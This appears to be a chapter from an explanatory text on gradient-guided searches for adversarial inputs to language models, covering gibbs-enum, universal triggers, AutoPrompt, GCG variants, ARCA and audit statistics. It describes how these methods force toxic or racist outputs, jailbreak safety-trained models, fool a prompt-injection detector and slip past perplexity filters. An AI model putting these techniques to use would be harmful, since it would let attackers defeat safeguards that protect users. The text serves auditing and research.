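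Gradient descent can't adjust Θ through an ordinary random draw, because a draw jumps from one token to another and has no slope. GBDA replaces it with a smooth imitation called the Gumbel-softmax. At a given position, the weight of token j is

weight of j = exp((Θ_j + noise_j) / T) / sum over all tokens v of exp((Θ_v + noise_v) / T)

The noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, with a fresh value for each token every time. Picking the token with the largest Θ + noise would give an exact random draw from the softmax probabilities. The formula instead spreads the weight over several tokens, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. Every step is smooth, so the gradient can pass back to Θ.

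The temperature, T, controls how close the blend is to a single token. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their values of Θ + noise are 1 and 0. At T = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the blend is far from a real token. At T = 0.1, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the blend is almost a real token. But the slope of the first weight with respect to its own entry in Θ falls from about 0.2 to 0.0005, which gives gradient descent little signal.

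After optimization, GBDA draws real tokens from Θ and tests each resulting text on the model until one succeeds or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Guo and colleagues include this check because a low loss on blended inputs does not guarantee that every real text drawn from Θ will work.

The draws can also fail because GBDA samples the token for each position independently. Suppose "red apple" and "green leaf" both fool the model, but "red leaf" and "green apple" do not. If Θ gives each word a probability of one half in its position, half the draws will fail. Testing several draws solves this with two words, but the chance of drawing a compatible combination can shrink quickly as more words depend on one another.

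GBDA worked well on classifiers. On a news-topic task, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, an earlier Google language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%, even though its loss also rewarded fluent text with a similar meaning to the original. But fooling a classifier is easier than the task He and Glass set, because any wrong label counts as a success, while a target reply has to match word for word. When Jones and colleagues used GBDA to search for prompts that produce specific toxic outputs, it almost always failed on three-token targets. They took the most probable token in each position instead of sampling several texts and testing them, as GBDA normally does, which may explain part of the failure.

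## Searching for one input per target and for a universal trigger

After their rounding experiment failed, He and Glass designed a search that uses a real input at every step. They named it gibbs-enum, after Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that redraws one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. Gibbs-enum also changes one word at a time, but picks the best word it can find instead of drawing one at random.

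### One input per target: gibbs-enum

The search starts with a trained dialogue model, one target sentence and a fixed input length. It then works as follows:

1. Fill the input with random words. If the input also has to look plausible, start from a sentence sampled from a separate language model.
2. At the first word, compute the gradient of the loss and list the 100 best-ranked replacements.
3. Run the model with each of the 100 in turn. Whenever one gives a lower loss than the best input so far, keep it.
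4. Move to the next word, compute a new gradient and test 100 replacements there. A pass through the whole input is one sweep.
5. Begin another sweep. Stop when a full sweep brings no improvement, or after 50 sweeps.
6. Repeat all of this from 10 random starts and keep the input with the lowest loss.

For a 15-word input, this takes at most 15 × 100 × 50 × 10 = 750,000 runs of the model per target, or 750 million for a list of 1,000 targets. The real number was probably far smaller, because He and Glass found that the loss settled quickly.

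The loss can never rise, since the search accepts only improvements. This guarantees that the search ends, but not that it ends at the best input. Suppose an input has two words, the vocabulary has three, and the search tests every word at each position. The losses are:

| First word | Second word: lamp | Second word: river | Second word: spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| river | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
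| spoon | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

From "lamp lamp", the search changes the first word to "river", for a loss of 4.0, and then the second, for a loss of 3.5. No single change improves on "river river", so the search stops there and misses "spoon spoon", which has a loss of 1.0. A search that starts with "spoon" as the second word finds the best input immediately. One random start in three does this, so the chance that ten starts all miss is (2/3)^10, or about 2%. With 15 positions and at least 10,000 words, the best input may be reachable from a far smaller share of starts.

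### What gibbs-enum found

He and Glass trained two kinds of model on each dataset. Both process the input word by word, updating an internal summary as they go. The "last-h" model generates its reply from only the final summary. The "attention" model also uses the summaries from earlier positions, weighted differently for each word of the reply.

The table gives the percentage of targets hit under the stricter thresholds (k = 1). Figures in brackets are the rates when the input also had to be plausible.

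| Training data | Model | Normal list | Malicious, greedy | Malicious, minimum criterion | Malicious, average criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | last-h | 65% | 0% | 13.6% (9.1%) | 53.9% (48.6%) |
| Ubuntu | attention | 82.8% | 0% | 16.7% (10.2%) | 57.7% (49.2%) |
| Switchboard | last-h | 99.4% | 0% | 0% (0%) | 18.9% (18.7%) |
| Switchboard | attention | 100% | 0% | 0.1% (0%) | 20.8% (19.6%) |
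| OpenSubtitles | last-h | 99.4% | 3% | 29.4% (8.8%) | 72.9% (59.4%) |
| OpenSubtitles | attention | 100% | 6.6% | 29.4% (9.8%) | 73.5% (60.8%) |

The normal-list figures count greedy hits for Ubuntu but minimum-criterion hits for the other two datasets, so Switchboard's 100% does not mean the search worked better there. On the random lists, the hit rate was 0% for every model and every criterion.

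On the Ubuntu attention model, gibbs-enum found real-word inputs for 82.8% of the normal replies, whereas continuous relaxation had found none after rounding. Every normal reply had a working input, but gibbs-enum failed to find one for 17% of them on this model and 35% on the last-h model.

Those misses limit what the zeros in the greedy column can show, particularly because insults are probably harder to elicit than normal replies. He and Glass took the zeros, along with their exhaustive test on tiny models, as evidence that greedy decoding is robust when the training data is friendly. The results support that conclusion for the models they tested but don't prove it.

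The OpenSubtitles results show that the search can find malicious greedy hits when they exist. Film dialogue contains many insults and threats, so the models trained on it learned such sentences directly. The rates of 3% and 6.6% correspond to about 30 and 66 targets, counting variants separately. The published hits include "that's enough", which is barely malicious.

Conversations in both Ubuntu and Switchboard are friendly, yet the search did much better on Ubuntu. He and Glass attribute this to the Ubuntu models depending more on their input. A language model that never saw the previous message had a perplexity of 61.7 on Ubuntu replies, compared with 52.1 and 51.0 for the dialogue models, which did see it. On Switchboard, the previous message lowered perplexity only from 42.0 to 40.3 and 40.7. The search can change only the input, so it has little control over replies that barely depend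 on the input. Dataset size may also matter, because the Switchboard models were trained on 1.2 million words and the Ubuntu models on 16 million, which gave the Switchboard models fewer chances to learn the vocabulary of threats.

The average-criterion rates may be underestimates, because the loss barely falls when the search raises the probability of a word that is already above the threshold. The paper's written summary slightly overstates some rates. It puts the average-criterion hit rates with plausible inputs above 20% for all three datasets, but the Switchboard figures are 18.7% and 19.6%.

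Relaxing the threshold to k = 2 raised the average-criterion rate on the two Ubuntu models to 76.7% and 79.2%. On Switchboard it roughly doubled the average-criterion rate, to 39.2% and 45%, but the minimum-criterion rate reached only 0.3% and 0.5%. The Switchboard models could therefore assign fairly high probability to most of an insult, but almost never to the offensive word itself.

### One trigger for many inputs

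Gibbs-enum produces an input that is a complete message, and the search doesn't optimize it to work alongside other text. Wallace and colleagues wanted a trigger that works in front of any text someone else has written. Finding one requires white-box access to the model, but using it doesn't, so one person could find a trigger and distribute it to people with no technical knowledge.

The universal search therefore minimizes an expectation, meaning an average over all the inputs that the trigger might meet:

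average over inputs of loss(target, model's output for trigger + input)

The search estimates this average from a batch of examples because nobody can compute it over every possible input. A swap can lower the average loss while making the trigger worse on most inputs. For example, if a swap changes the loss by −3 on one input and by +1 on two others, the average change is about −0.33, so the search accepts it. A "universal" trigger is therefore optimized for average performance and isn't guaranteed to work on every input.

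The attacker first chooses the trigger's length. Longer triggers are more effective but harder to hide. On a film-review classifier, one added word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%. The search starts with a repeated filler, such as "the the the", and joins it to every example in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch, ranks the vocabulary for each position and tests the best-ranked tokens by their loss on that batch. It then repeats this with new batches.

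Wallace and colleagues added beam search, which keeps several partial solutions instead of one. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidate tokens per position, each step after the first position tries 20 tokens in each of the 5 triggers kept so far, scores all 100 results and keeps the best 5. In the "lamp lamp" example, a search with a beam size of 2 keeps both "river lamp" (4.0) and "spoon lamp" (4.5) after the first position. At the second position, "spoon lamp" leads to the best input, "spoon spoon", which a search that kept only one partial solution would have missed.

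Beam search gave little or no improvement on classifiers but helped substantially on reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by copying words from a paragraph. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used 100 candidates and a beam size of 1, which makes the procedure close to gibbs-enum with an averaged loss.

They also found that random restarts all reached a similar loss and concluded that many effective triggers exist. Restarts did help He and Glass at first. The difference makes sense if a broad goal, such as a wrong label or a kind of content, can be reached in many more ways than one exact sentence can.

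When a model's tokens include word fragments, typing out a trigger can change its tokens. For example, if the search places the token "sun" directly before the token "flower", the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may read "sunflower" as a single token. The model then receives a different sequence from the one the search optimized. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger to text and split it into tokens again after each replacement. They found that this problem rarely affected the optimization with triggers of three to six tokens.

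For classifiers and reading comprehension, universality was measured on examples that the search had not used. A three-word trigger lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In reading comprehension, a trigger containing a chosen name was placed at the start of each paragraph, and the model answered 48.3% of "who" questions with that name. Without the surrounding tokens, the name succeeded for 13.8%.

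The approach still works on recent classifiers. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a popular detector of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a language model that processes it. They optimized one trigger over 50 injections, and adding it to new injections made the detector label the great majority of them as harmless.

### The GPT-2 trigger

Wallace and colleagues attacked the smallest public version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. Their search started from six copies of the token "a" and returned a nonsensical sequence of six tokens, one of which names a racial group.

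They generated 100 texts from the trigger, drawing each token from the ten most probable. They labeled the texts themselves and judged 98% racial or offensive and 63% explicitly racist. When they used only the name of the racial group as the prompt, 2% of 100 texts were explicitly racist. This difference is far too large to be chance, so the trigger does not work merely by mentioning the group. Replacing the name with that of another group still led to abusive text.

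The published percentages contain a mistake, because 63% racist, 20% racial but not racist, 25% offensive but not racist and 2% neither add up to 110%. If the 25% should be 15%, the total is 100% and the first three categories add up to the reported 98%. The 63% would then stand, though with only 100 texts its margin of error is about nine percentage points. The team acknowledges that judging what is racist is highly subjective, and reports no check by independent raters.

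The evidence for universality is weaker for the GPT-2 trigger than for the classifier triggers. The simplified GPT-2 search left out the user texts, so its loss doesn't average over inputs or favor a trigger that works in front of many different messages. Such a trigger may well work in front of user inputs anyway, but the 63% doesn't measure this, because GPT-2 received only the trigger when it generated the 100 labeled texts. Wallace and colleagues show racist continuations of a few ordinary openings, such as one about the speaker's mother, but they don't report how often these occurred.

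A single group name is a weak baseline because it sets no tone. A hostile half-sentence about the same group that a person could write in a minute might also have produced racist text most of the time. Without that comparison, the result shows that the search can find an effective prompt, but not that it finds a better one than a person would.

GPT-2's 63% rate of racist samples is still a much stronger result than a hit in He and Glass's experiments, where a reply that just meets the threshold might appear once in several hundred million samples. The gap is partly due to the goal, because any racist text counted for GPT-2 but only one exact sentence counted for the dialogue models. It is also partly due to the training data, since GPT-2 learned from web pages rather than support chats.

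Heidenreich and Williams, who applied the search to other topics, advise writing the targets as sentence fragments, such as "the world looks flat so it is flat".

### AutoPrompt: the same loop for extracting knowledge

Shin and colleagues, including Wallace, used almost the same loop to find out what a model had learned before fine-tuning. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model built on the same design. Both are masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in text.

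AutoPrompt tests a model's knowledge of sentiment by giving it a film review followed by a few trigger tokens and a blank, then checking which words the model considers probable for the blank. Suppose "wonderful" and "superb" stand for a positive review, and "awful" and "dull" for a negative one. If the model gives the first pair probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 and the second pair 0.04 and 0.02, the totals are 0.15 and 0.06, so the review counts as positive. AutoPrompt searches for a trigger that maximizes the probability of the correct label across many reviews.

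AutoPrompt automatically chooses the words that stand for each label. It trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal vector at the blank. It then feeds the classifier the model's output embedding for each word and keeps the words that score highest for each label. Using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while changing the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

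The trigger tokens start as blanks, and the search ranks and tests replacements in the usual way. Shin and colleagues used one batch of examples to rank candidates and another to choose among them. After each iteration, they measured the trigger on a third set of examples, and they returned the best trigger found at any point. These precautions reduce the risk of picking a trigger that happens to suit one small batch.

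The triggers worked better than handwritten prompts. On film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. On LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge, BERT had answered correctly 31.1% of the time with handwritten prompts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had raised accuracy to 39.6% by collecting and paraphrasing prompts and combining the resulting answers. AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with a single seven-token trigger for each type of fact.

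Jiang and colleagues point out that any prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a different prompt might bring out facts that the first one missed. Similarly, a search that finds no toxic text may have missed an input that would produce it.

A trigger can also succeed misleadingly, by supplying part of the answer itself. To limit this, Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns from the triggers for facts, along with any token that was a correct answer in their training examples. When one label was much more common than the others, the triggers still often just made that label more probable for every input. AutoPrompt also learned from up to 1,000 facts of each type, while the people who wrote prompts by hand used none, so the comparison favors the search.

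AutoPrompt can be turned into an attack just by making the search raise the probability of a harmful reply instead of the correct label. Shin and colleagues note that the method is easy to apply to models that write from left to right, as long as the blank comes last. Jones and colleagues later used AutoPrompt as a baseline in their search for toxic output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) then made a small change. It draws candidate replacements from all positions and makes the best single swap among them, whereas AutoPrompt tests replacements for one position at a time.

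### One problem, many searches

Ben-Tov and Sharif built their toolkit, TROPT, on the observation that all these methods solve the same problem:

best trigger = the t that minimizes the sum over examples i of loss(model(prefix i + t + suffix i), target i)

The prefix and suffix are the fixed text before and after the trigger, and either can be empty. The searches differ in what goes into the formula and in the method used to find t.

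| Search | Text before the trigger | Text after the trigger | Target | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gibbs-enum | none | none | one exact reply | one |
| Universal search with user texts | none | a user's message | texts of a chosen kind | many |
| AutoPrompt for sentiment | a film review | a blank | words for the correct label | many |
| GCG in its basic form | a harmful request | end of the message | a reply that begins by agreeing | one |

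This common form makes a fair comparison possible. Earlier studies tested each new method with its own models, losses and amounts of computation, so nobody could tell which part produced an improvement. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 methods the same task and the same limit on computation, roughly that of one original GCG run. The task was jailbreaking, or getting a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They used four open models with 8 to 26 billion weights, 15 harmful requests and three random starts, and ranked the methods on each of the 180 combinations by the lowest loss reached.

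HotFlip came last by a significant margin. In this comparison, it made the swap with the best gradient score without running the model to check the loss, so the exact check that gibbs-enum, the universal search and AutoPrompt all added seems essential. Two continuous methods, GBDA and the related PEZ, also did poorly. PAL and MAC, two modified versions of GCG, had the best average ranks, about 3 and 3.5, compared with about 4.5 for GCG. PAL slightly changes how GCG draws candidates, and MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. Gaps of 1.48 or more were statistically significant, and on the unrounded figures PAL was significantly better than GCG but MAC was not.

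Surprisingly, RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, level with GCG. A well-designed search that tests random swaps can therefore do as well as the standard gradient-guided one. The gradient still helps, since PAL was about two ranks ahead of RAL, but it helps less than its central place in these methods suggests. This fits Cardoso and colleagues' finding that gradient scores are poor at ordering the better candidates. RAL needs no white-box access, but it does need the probabilities that the model gives to the target reply, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot see.

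The ranking agreed closely with a ranking by how harmful the models' replies were (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order) and with one from a very different task, pushing planted passages up a search engine's results (0.94). TROPT includes a ready-made search for toxic comments, but the ranking does not cover that task. The same methods would probably do well on toxic text, because the rankings were so similar across two such different tasks, although Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune each method to each setting.

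In a separate experiment, they kept the search method fixed and varied the loss, the target and the starting text. They optimized each trigger for one harmful request and then measured how well it worked on 100 others. Replacing the loss or adding to it brought no consistent gain. The usual target is a stock phrase of agreement. Replacing it with the words that the same model produced after researchers had disabled its refusals raised the median score by more than half. Starting from a handwritten instruction instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, though the results varied more from run to run.

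The highest scores, all above 60%, came from surrounding the trigger with a long jailbreak prompt that other researchers had written by hand. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that most of this success was due to the handwritten text rather than the optimized tokens.

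## Searching over prompt and output together with ARCA

Gibbs-enum and the universal search both start from toxic sentences that someone has already written. An auditor may not know which sentences to write, and the most worrying outputs may be ones nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues therefore designed ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) to search for any pair of prompt and output that scores high on an auditing objective, provided that the model gives that output in response to that prompt.

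### The objective and its relaxed form

Let x be the prompt, o the output, f(x) the model's greedy completion of x, and φ(x, o) the auditing objective. The auditor wants to

maximize φ(x, o) over all prompts and outputs for which f(x) = o

ARCA edits the output as well as the prompt, so it can move directly towards a toxic sentence and look for a prompt that leads to it. Until it finds one, the model would answer the current prompt with something other than the current output. Since the prompt determines the greedy output, an auditor could instead search over prompts alone and score whatever the model produces. But if toxic outputs are rare, almost every prompt leads to a harmless one, and the score barely changes from one prompt to the next.

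The condition f(x) = o provides no useful gradient, so the log-probability takes its place, as in the searches with a fixed target:

maximize φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The number λ balances the two parts. If it is too low, the search can settle on a very toxic output that the model would never produce, and if it is too high, on a probable but harmless one. ARCA still checks the original condition after every update. It reports a success only when greedy decoding gives exactly o and φ is above a chosen threshold, so the relaxed objective can make the search miss a pair but can't make a mismatched pair count as a success.

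### Why the ordinary gradient fails for output tokens

The log-probability of a three-token output is

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + log p(o₃ | x, o₁, o₂)

The second token, o₂, appears in two of these terms. In the middle term, the model computes its probability, and in the last term, it is part of the input. HotFlip's estimate uses the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, which the model uses only to compute the last term. The gradient therefore indicates how a new second token would affect the probability of the third, but not how probable the new token itself is after the prompt and o₁.

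For the last output token, no later terms exist, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero. After the prompt "the cat sat on the", for example, a search that used only this gradient would rate "mat" and "parliament" equally.

Prompt tokens don't have this problem, because the model processes the whole prompt before it computes the probability of any output token. Gibbs-enum and the universal search change only the input, so the ordinary gradient was enough for them.

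### Splitting the objective in two

Suppose ARCA is considering a token v for one position in the output. The relaxed objective is then the sum of two terms:

autoregressive term = λ log p(earlier output tokens, v | x)

linear term = φ(x, output containing v) + λ log p(later output tokens | x, earlier output tokens, v)

ARCA computes the autoregressive term exactly for the whole vocabulary, which provides information that the gradient lacks. The computation takes a single forward pass, because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token.

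Computing the linear term exactly would take a separate forward pass for each candidate, so ARCA estimates it. It creates 32 versions of the text, each with a random token in the position, and averages their gradients. The versions go through the model as one batch, so this takes only one backward pass. ARCA then multiplies the average gradient by the embedding table to score every token.

HotFlip, the universal search and AutoPrompt take the gradient only at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging gradients over several tokens makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate for distant tokens. In the earlier "lamp" example, where a lower loss was better, the gradient at "lamp" was (0.5, −2), which made "river" look like the best replacement even though it raised the loss. Averaging the gradients at "lamp", "spoon" and "river" gives (0.5, 1), and the estimated change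 becomes +0.5 for "river", "spoon" and "cloud" alike. This is exact for "river" and "cloud" but wrong for "spoon", which lowers the loss by 0.25. Averaging improved the estimate for the distant tokens but worsened it for a near one, so the search still needs to compute the exact loss for a shortlist of tokens.

### One update, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants outputs about fruit. The prompt is "my lunch is a", the current output is "lamp pie", and λ is 1. ARCA is updating the first output token while "pie" stays fixed. The objective φ is the sum of the output tokens' fruit scores, and the table leaves out the score for "pie" because it is constant.

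| Candidate | Autoregressive term (exact) | Linear term (estimated) | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plum | −4 | −2 | −6 | −5.1 |
| meat | −3 | −4 | −7 | −8 |
| quince | −9 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10 |
| durian | −10 | −0.8 | −10.8 | −11.2 |

With a shortlist of two, ARCA tests "plum" and "meat" exactly and chooses "plum". Ranking candidates by the linear term alone would shortlist "quince" and "durian" instead, which are fruits but very improbable after this prompt.

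The model still assigns a higher probability to "meat" than to "plum" after this prompt, so greedy decoding would not produce "plum pie" and the search has not yet succeeded. ARCA next updates "pie", then returns to the prompt, where it might change "lunch" to "dessert" and make "plum pie" the greedy completion.

In practice, ARCA starts with a random prompt and a random output. In each round, it updates each prompt token and then each output token, testing 32 candidates per position. It stops if it has not succeeded after 50 rounds. For prompt tokens, it sets the autoregressive term to zero and relies on the averaged gradient.

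### Results on fixed toxic targets

Jones and colleagues audited GPT-2 large, which has 762 million weights, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. They first searched only for prompts, with the output fixed to one of the toxic comments of one, two or three tokens described earlier. They tried prompts of two to eight tokens and ran each algorithm five times per target.

ARCA nearly always did better than AutoPrompt and GBDA, especially on longer targets. For three-token targets on GPT-2, ARCA's normalized success rate was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. This rate counts only targets that at least one run reached. On GPT-J, GBDA found few, if any, working prompts. ARCA was also fast, taking 11.5 seconds on average to find a prompt for a three-token target on a single GPU.

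Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt here to averaging the gradients. The only other difference in how the two algorithms rank candidates is the split, which has no effect when the output is fixed, because the search never ranks output tokens and so never uses the autoregressive term.

The methods ranked in the same order for harmless targets. When the targets were the names of the 100 current US senators, ARCA found prompts for GPT-2 in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%, while GBDA never exceeded 5%. Many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalized words, so the team repeated the test with only lowercase tokens in the prompts. ARCA's rate fell to 55% and AutoPrompt's to 30%. These are plain success rates over all the targets.

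Some of the targets labeled toxic are less toxic in context. The published results include the prompt "guinea" followed by "pig", and "winners and" followed by "losers". Raters may well have considered "pig" an insult as an entire comment, but it is harmless after "guinea". The search counts both pairs as successes because it checks only whether the output matches the target.

### What the normalized rate hides

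The 58% figure doesn't show how many three-token targets the algorithms reached. Jones and colleagues say that every method failed more often than it succeeded on them. We can estimate the number from GBDA's results on GPT-2, where its plain success rate was below 1% and its normalized rate was 4%. The normalized rate is the plain rate divided by the share of targets that at least one run reached, so this share was probably no more than about a quarter, or some 150 of the 592 targets. ARCA's plain success rate would then be about 15% at most. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded and combine several prompt lengths.

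ARCA succeeded about twice as often as AutoPrompt on either measure, because normalizing divides all the rates by the same number.

However, normalizing makes difficult targets look easier. Suppose ARCA has a 5% chance of reaching a particular target in each run, and the other two algorithms never reach it. The chance that at least one of five ARCA runs succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If none succeeds, the target is left out of the calculation. ARCA's normalized success rate on a group of targets like this one would therefore be 0.05/0.23, or about 22%, rather than 5%. An auditor who took 58% as the chance of finding a reachable output would be too optimistic.

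### Toxic outputs that nobody specified

Jones and colleagues then used ARCA to search for the output as well as the prompt. They looked for non-toxic prompts with toxic greedy completions, using the token-by-token toxicity score described earlier. They tried outputs of several lengths, with prompts one token longer, the same length or one token shorter, and reported average success rates over 200 random restarts.

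ARCA reliably found pairs that met the toxicity conditions on both models, while AutoPrompt never found one at any length. Jones and colleagues attribute AutoPrompt's failure to the missing autoregressive term. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because AutoPrompt also lacked the averaged gradients. But on the fixed targets, where averaging was the only difference in the ranking, AutoPrompt succeeded half as often as ARCA, so the lack of averaging alone is unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

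ARCA also outperformed AutoPrompt in a search for French or German prompts with English completions. It found some pairs while AutoPrompt found none, but it failed more often than on the toxicity task.

### How the search fools a classifier

Jones and colleagues used the token-by-token score because their search had fooled neural toxicity classifiers. They don't report how often this happened, but it is unsurprising, since a search that maximizes a classifier's score is also a search for adversarial examples against it.

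Even a very accurate classifier would be vulnerable. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 1.3 × 10^14 three-token outputs. If the classifier wrongly gave a high toxicity score to one in a million of them, the search would have about 130 million mistakes to find. Most of these outputs would be jumbles, unlike the human-written comments that developers usually use to train and test classifiers. If the model rarely produces real insults, the search may reach a misjudged jumble more easily than an insult.

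Jones and colleagues computed a unigram score by running Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier built on BERT, on single tokens only. Scoring each token separately avoids mistakes about odd combinations. The list of ratings is short enough for a person to check, and ARCA can look them up instead of estimating them with a gradient.

Ignoring combinations also causes errors, as the language experiment shows. In one published result, the model completed the French prompt "par" with "allelism". "Par" is a French word, and the score rated "allelism" as English, but the model had only finished the word "parallelism". Similarly, it completed the German prompt "Typ" with "ical of". These pairs score well without showing the switch from one language to another that the auditors wanted to find.

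The toxicity results have a similar weakness. To get more readable pairs, Jones and colleagues added a fluency term and made some prompts begin with a celebrity's name. In several of the published pairs, the rest of the prompt already hints at a crime, though each of its words has a low toxicity rating, and the output completes the accusation. The output is still defamatory, but a person would hesitate to call the prompt innocuous.

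Reviewers can discard such pairs, and an audit can find a problem even if the score is high for only some examples of it. If ARCA finds one defamatory sentence about a celebrity, the auditors can look for others that the score would have missed. But computing a success rate doesn't require manual review, so the published rates measure how often ARCA satisfied the score rather than how often a person would agree with it.

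### What an audit proves

Each prompt-output pair that ARCA finds is an existence proof. Anyone with the model can reproduce the output by running greedy decoding on the prompt, and the approximations in the search don't affect this result. People still have to judge whether the output is a failure, as the "guinea pig" example shows.

Finding a prompt and output with ARCA doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use. Many systems sample their output, and a greedy completion can be improbable under sampling. If each of three tokens is the model's top choice with a probability of 0.2, the whole output has a probability of 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If the prompt is an odd sequence of tokens, it may also never come up unless an attacker uses it.

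In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a particular kind of output to a fixed prompt. They change the model's weights so that the rare output becomes common, sample from the changed model and correct for the change. If the changed model is ten million times as likely as the original to produce a certain output, they count each occurrence as one ten-millionth of an occurrence. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, using events with independently estimated probabilities. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. That is imprecise, but sampling from the original model would take at least ten million outputs, on average, to produce one example.

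Some methods that estimate how often random inputs lead to a given output also use adversarial search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), for example, adapts GCG to find inputs that produce the output. The estimator then reduces each input's weight in proportion to how much more often the search proposes it than it would normally occur. If the search finds no input that produces the output, the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest outputs. These zeros were all wrong, because the next tokens they studied, in small models, had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

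An audit that finds no failures does not prove that the model has none. Jones and colleagues list such a proof as an unsolved task, and Carlini and colleagues found that ARCA failed in nearly 90% of their harder test cases.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 shows how much the result can depend on the search method. The organizers fine-tuned a model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten planted triggers. Contestants received all the targets and had to find inputs for 80 of them without seeing the planted triggers. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on the 1.4-billion-parameter version, scoring the similarity between each greedy output and its target from 0 to 1. ARCA averaged 0.358, standard GCG 0.068, and the winning team's version of GCG 0.987. An auditor who had used only standard GCG would have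 seen little sign that the model could produce nearly all the targets.

Unlike an ordinary auditor, the contestants knew the planted triggers for the other 20 targets, and one team found that starting from a trigger for one target greatly sped up the search for another. Even so, the inputs they found bore little resemblance to the planted ones. The best similarity score for the triggers was 0.167, about what random sentences of the same kind would get. An auditor who finds one input that produces an output therefore can't be sure it is the input an attacker would use.

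A failed search does not prove that no working input exists, and how much evidence it provides depends on how often the search succeeds when there is one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can produce a certain toxic output. A failure lowers that chance to about 30% if the search finds 58% of reachable outputs, but only to about 47% if it finds 10%. To estimate the search's success rate, the auditor would need to test it on outputs that are known to be reachable and about as hard to elicit as the one in question.

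## Making the found inputs read like ordinary language

Ordinary users don't type jumbled text, so an auditor who finds a jumble that produces an insult learns little about what those users will see. A perplexity filter can also block an attacker's jumbles. Mehrabi and colleagues add that a voice assistant receives its input from speech recognition, which produces ordinary language, so a string of word fragments can't reach it. Researchers have therefore tried to make the search return text that a person might write.

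### Why an unconstrained search returns nonsense

The basic searches optimize only for the probability of the target. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) notes that GCG, one such search, does not favor preserving fluency or grammar.

A search that ignores fluency will almost certainly end in nonsense, because nonsensical sequences far outnumber fluent ones. At a perplexity of 40, there are about 40^6, or 4 billion, typical six-token sequences, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows 1.6 × 10^28 sequences in total. By this rough estimate, fewer than one sequence in a billion billion reads like normal text.

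Changing one token at a time makes it harder to keep the text fluent. To get from "the dog is asleep" to "the dogs are asleep", a search has to pass through "the dogs is asleep" or "the dog are asleep". If the search penalizes bad grammar, it may reject both and never reach "the dogs are asleep".

How natural the prompts read also depends on the model under attack. Jones and colleagues used GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, to compute the perplexity of the prompts that ARCA found for toxic comments. Depending on prompt length, log-perplexity was 0.6 to 5 points lower for GPT-J than for GPT-2, which puts perplexity at between about half and 1/150 of the GPT-2 figure, although the search had no fluency term. Jones and colleagues expect auditing to return more natural prompts as models improve, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

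### Adding a fluency term to the loss

The most direct remedy is to add the input's own improbability to the loss:

loss = target loss + λ × average negative log-likelihood of the input tokens

Suppose a jumble has a target loss of 2 and an average negative log-likelihood of 11, while a readable sentence scores 4 on both. With λ = 0, the jumble has the lower total, 2 compared with 4. With λ = 0.5, the sentence has the lower total, 6 compared with 7.5. The totals are equal when λ is about 0.29.

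He and Glass set λ to 1 and scored the input with a separate language model. They switched off the fluency term whenever the input met the plausibility threshold, so that the search could focus on the target.

This constraint sharply reduced hits under the minimum criterion, which applies to every word of the target. For the attention models, malicious hits fell by about two fifths on Ubuntu (from 16.7% to 10.2% of targets) and two thirds on OpenSubtitles (from 29.4% to 9.8%). Under the average criterion, they fell by only 15% and 17%. This may be because many inputs can make the common words of an insult probable, while the offensive word requires a more unusual input.

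Part of the loss may come from the search rather than the models, because a search with two goals can get stuck more easily. He and Glass did not run the normal list with the fluency term, which would have shown how many reachable replies the search missed.

Inputs that pass the plausibility test don't always make sense. One accepted Switchboard input begins with "i" five times in a row. People repeat themselves on the telephone, so a model trained on transcripts may assign this input a high probability. Language models can also assign high probability to repetition that no person would produce.

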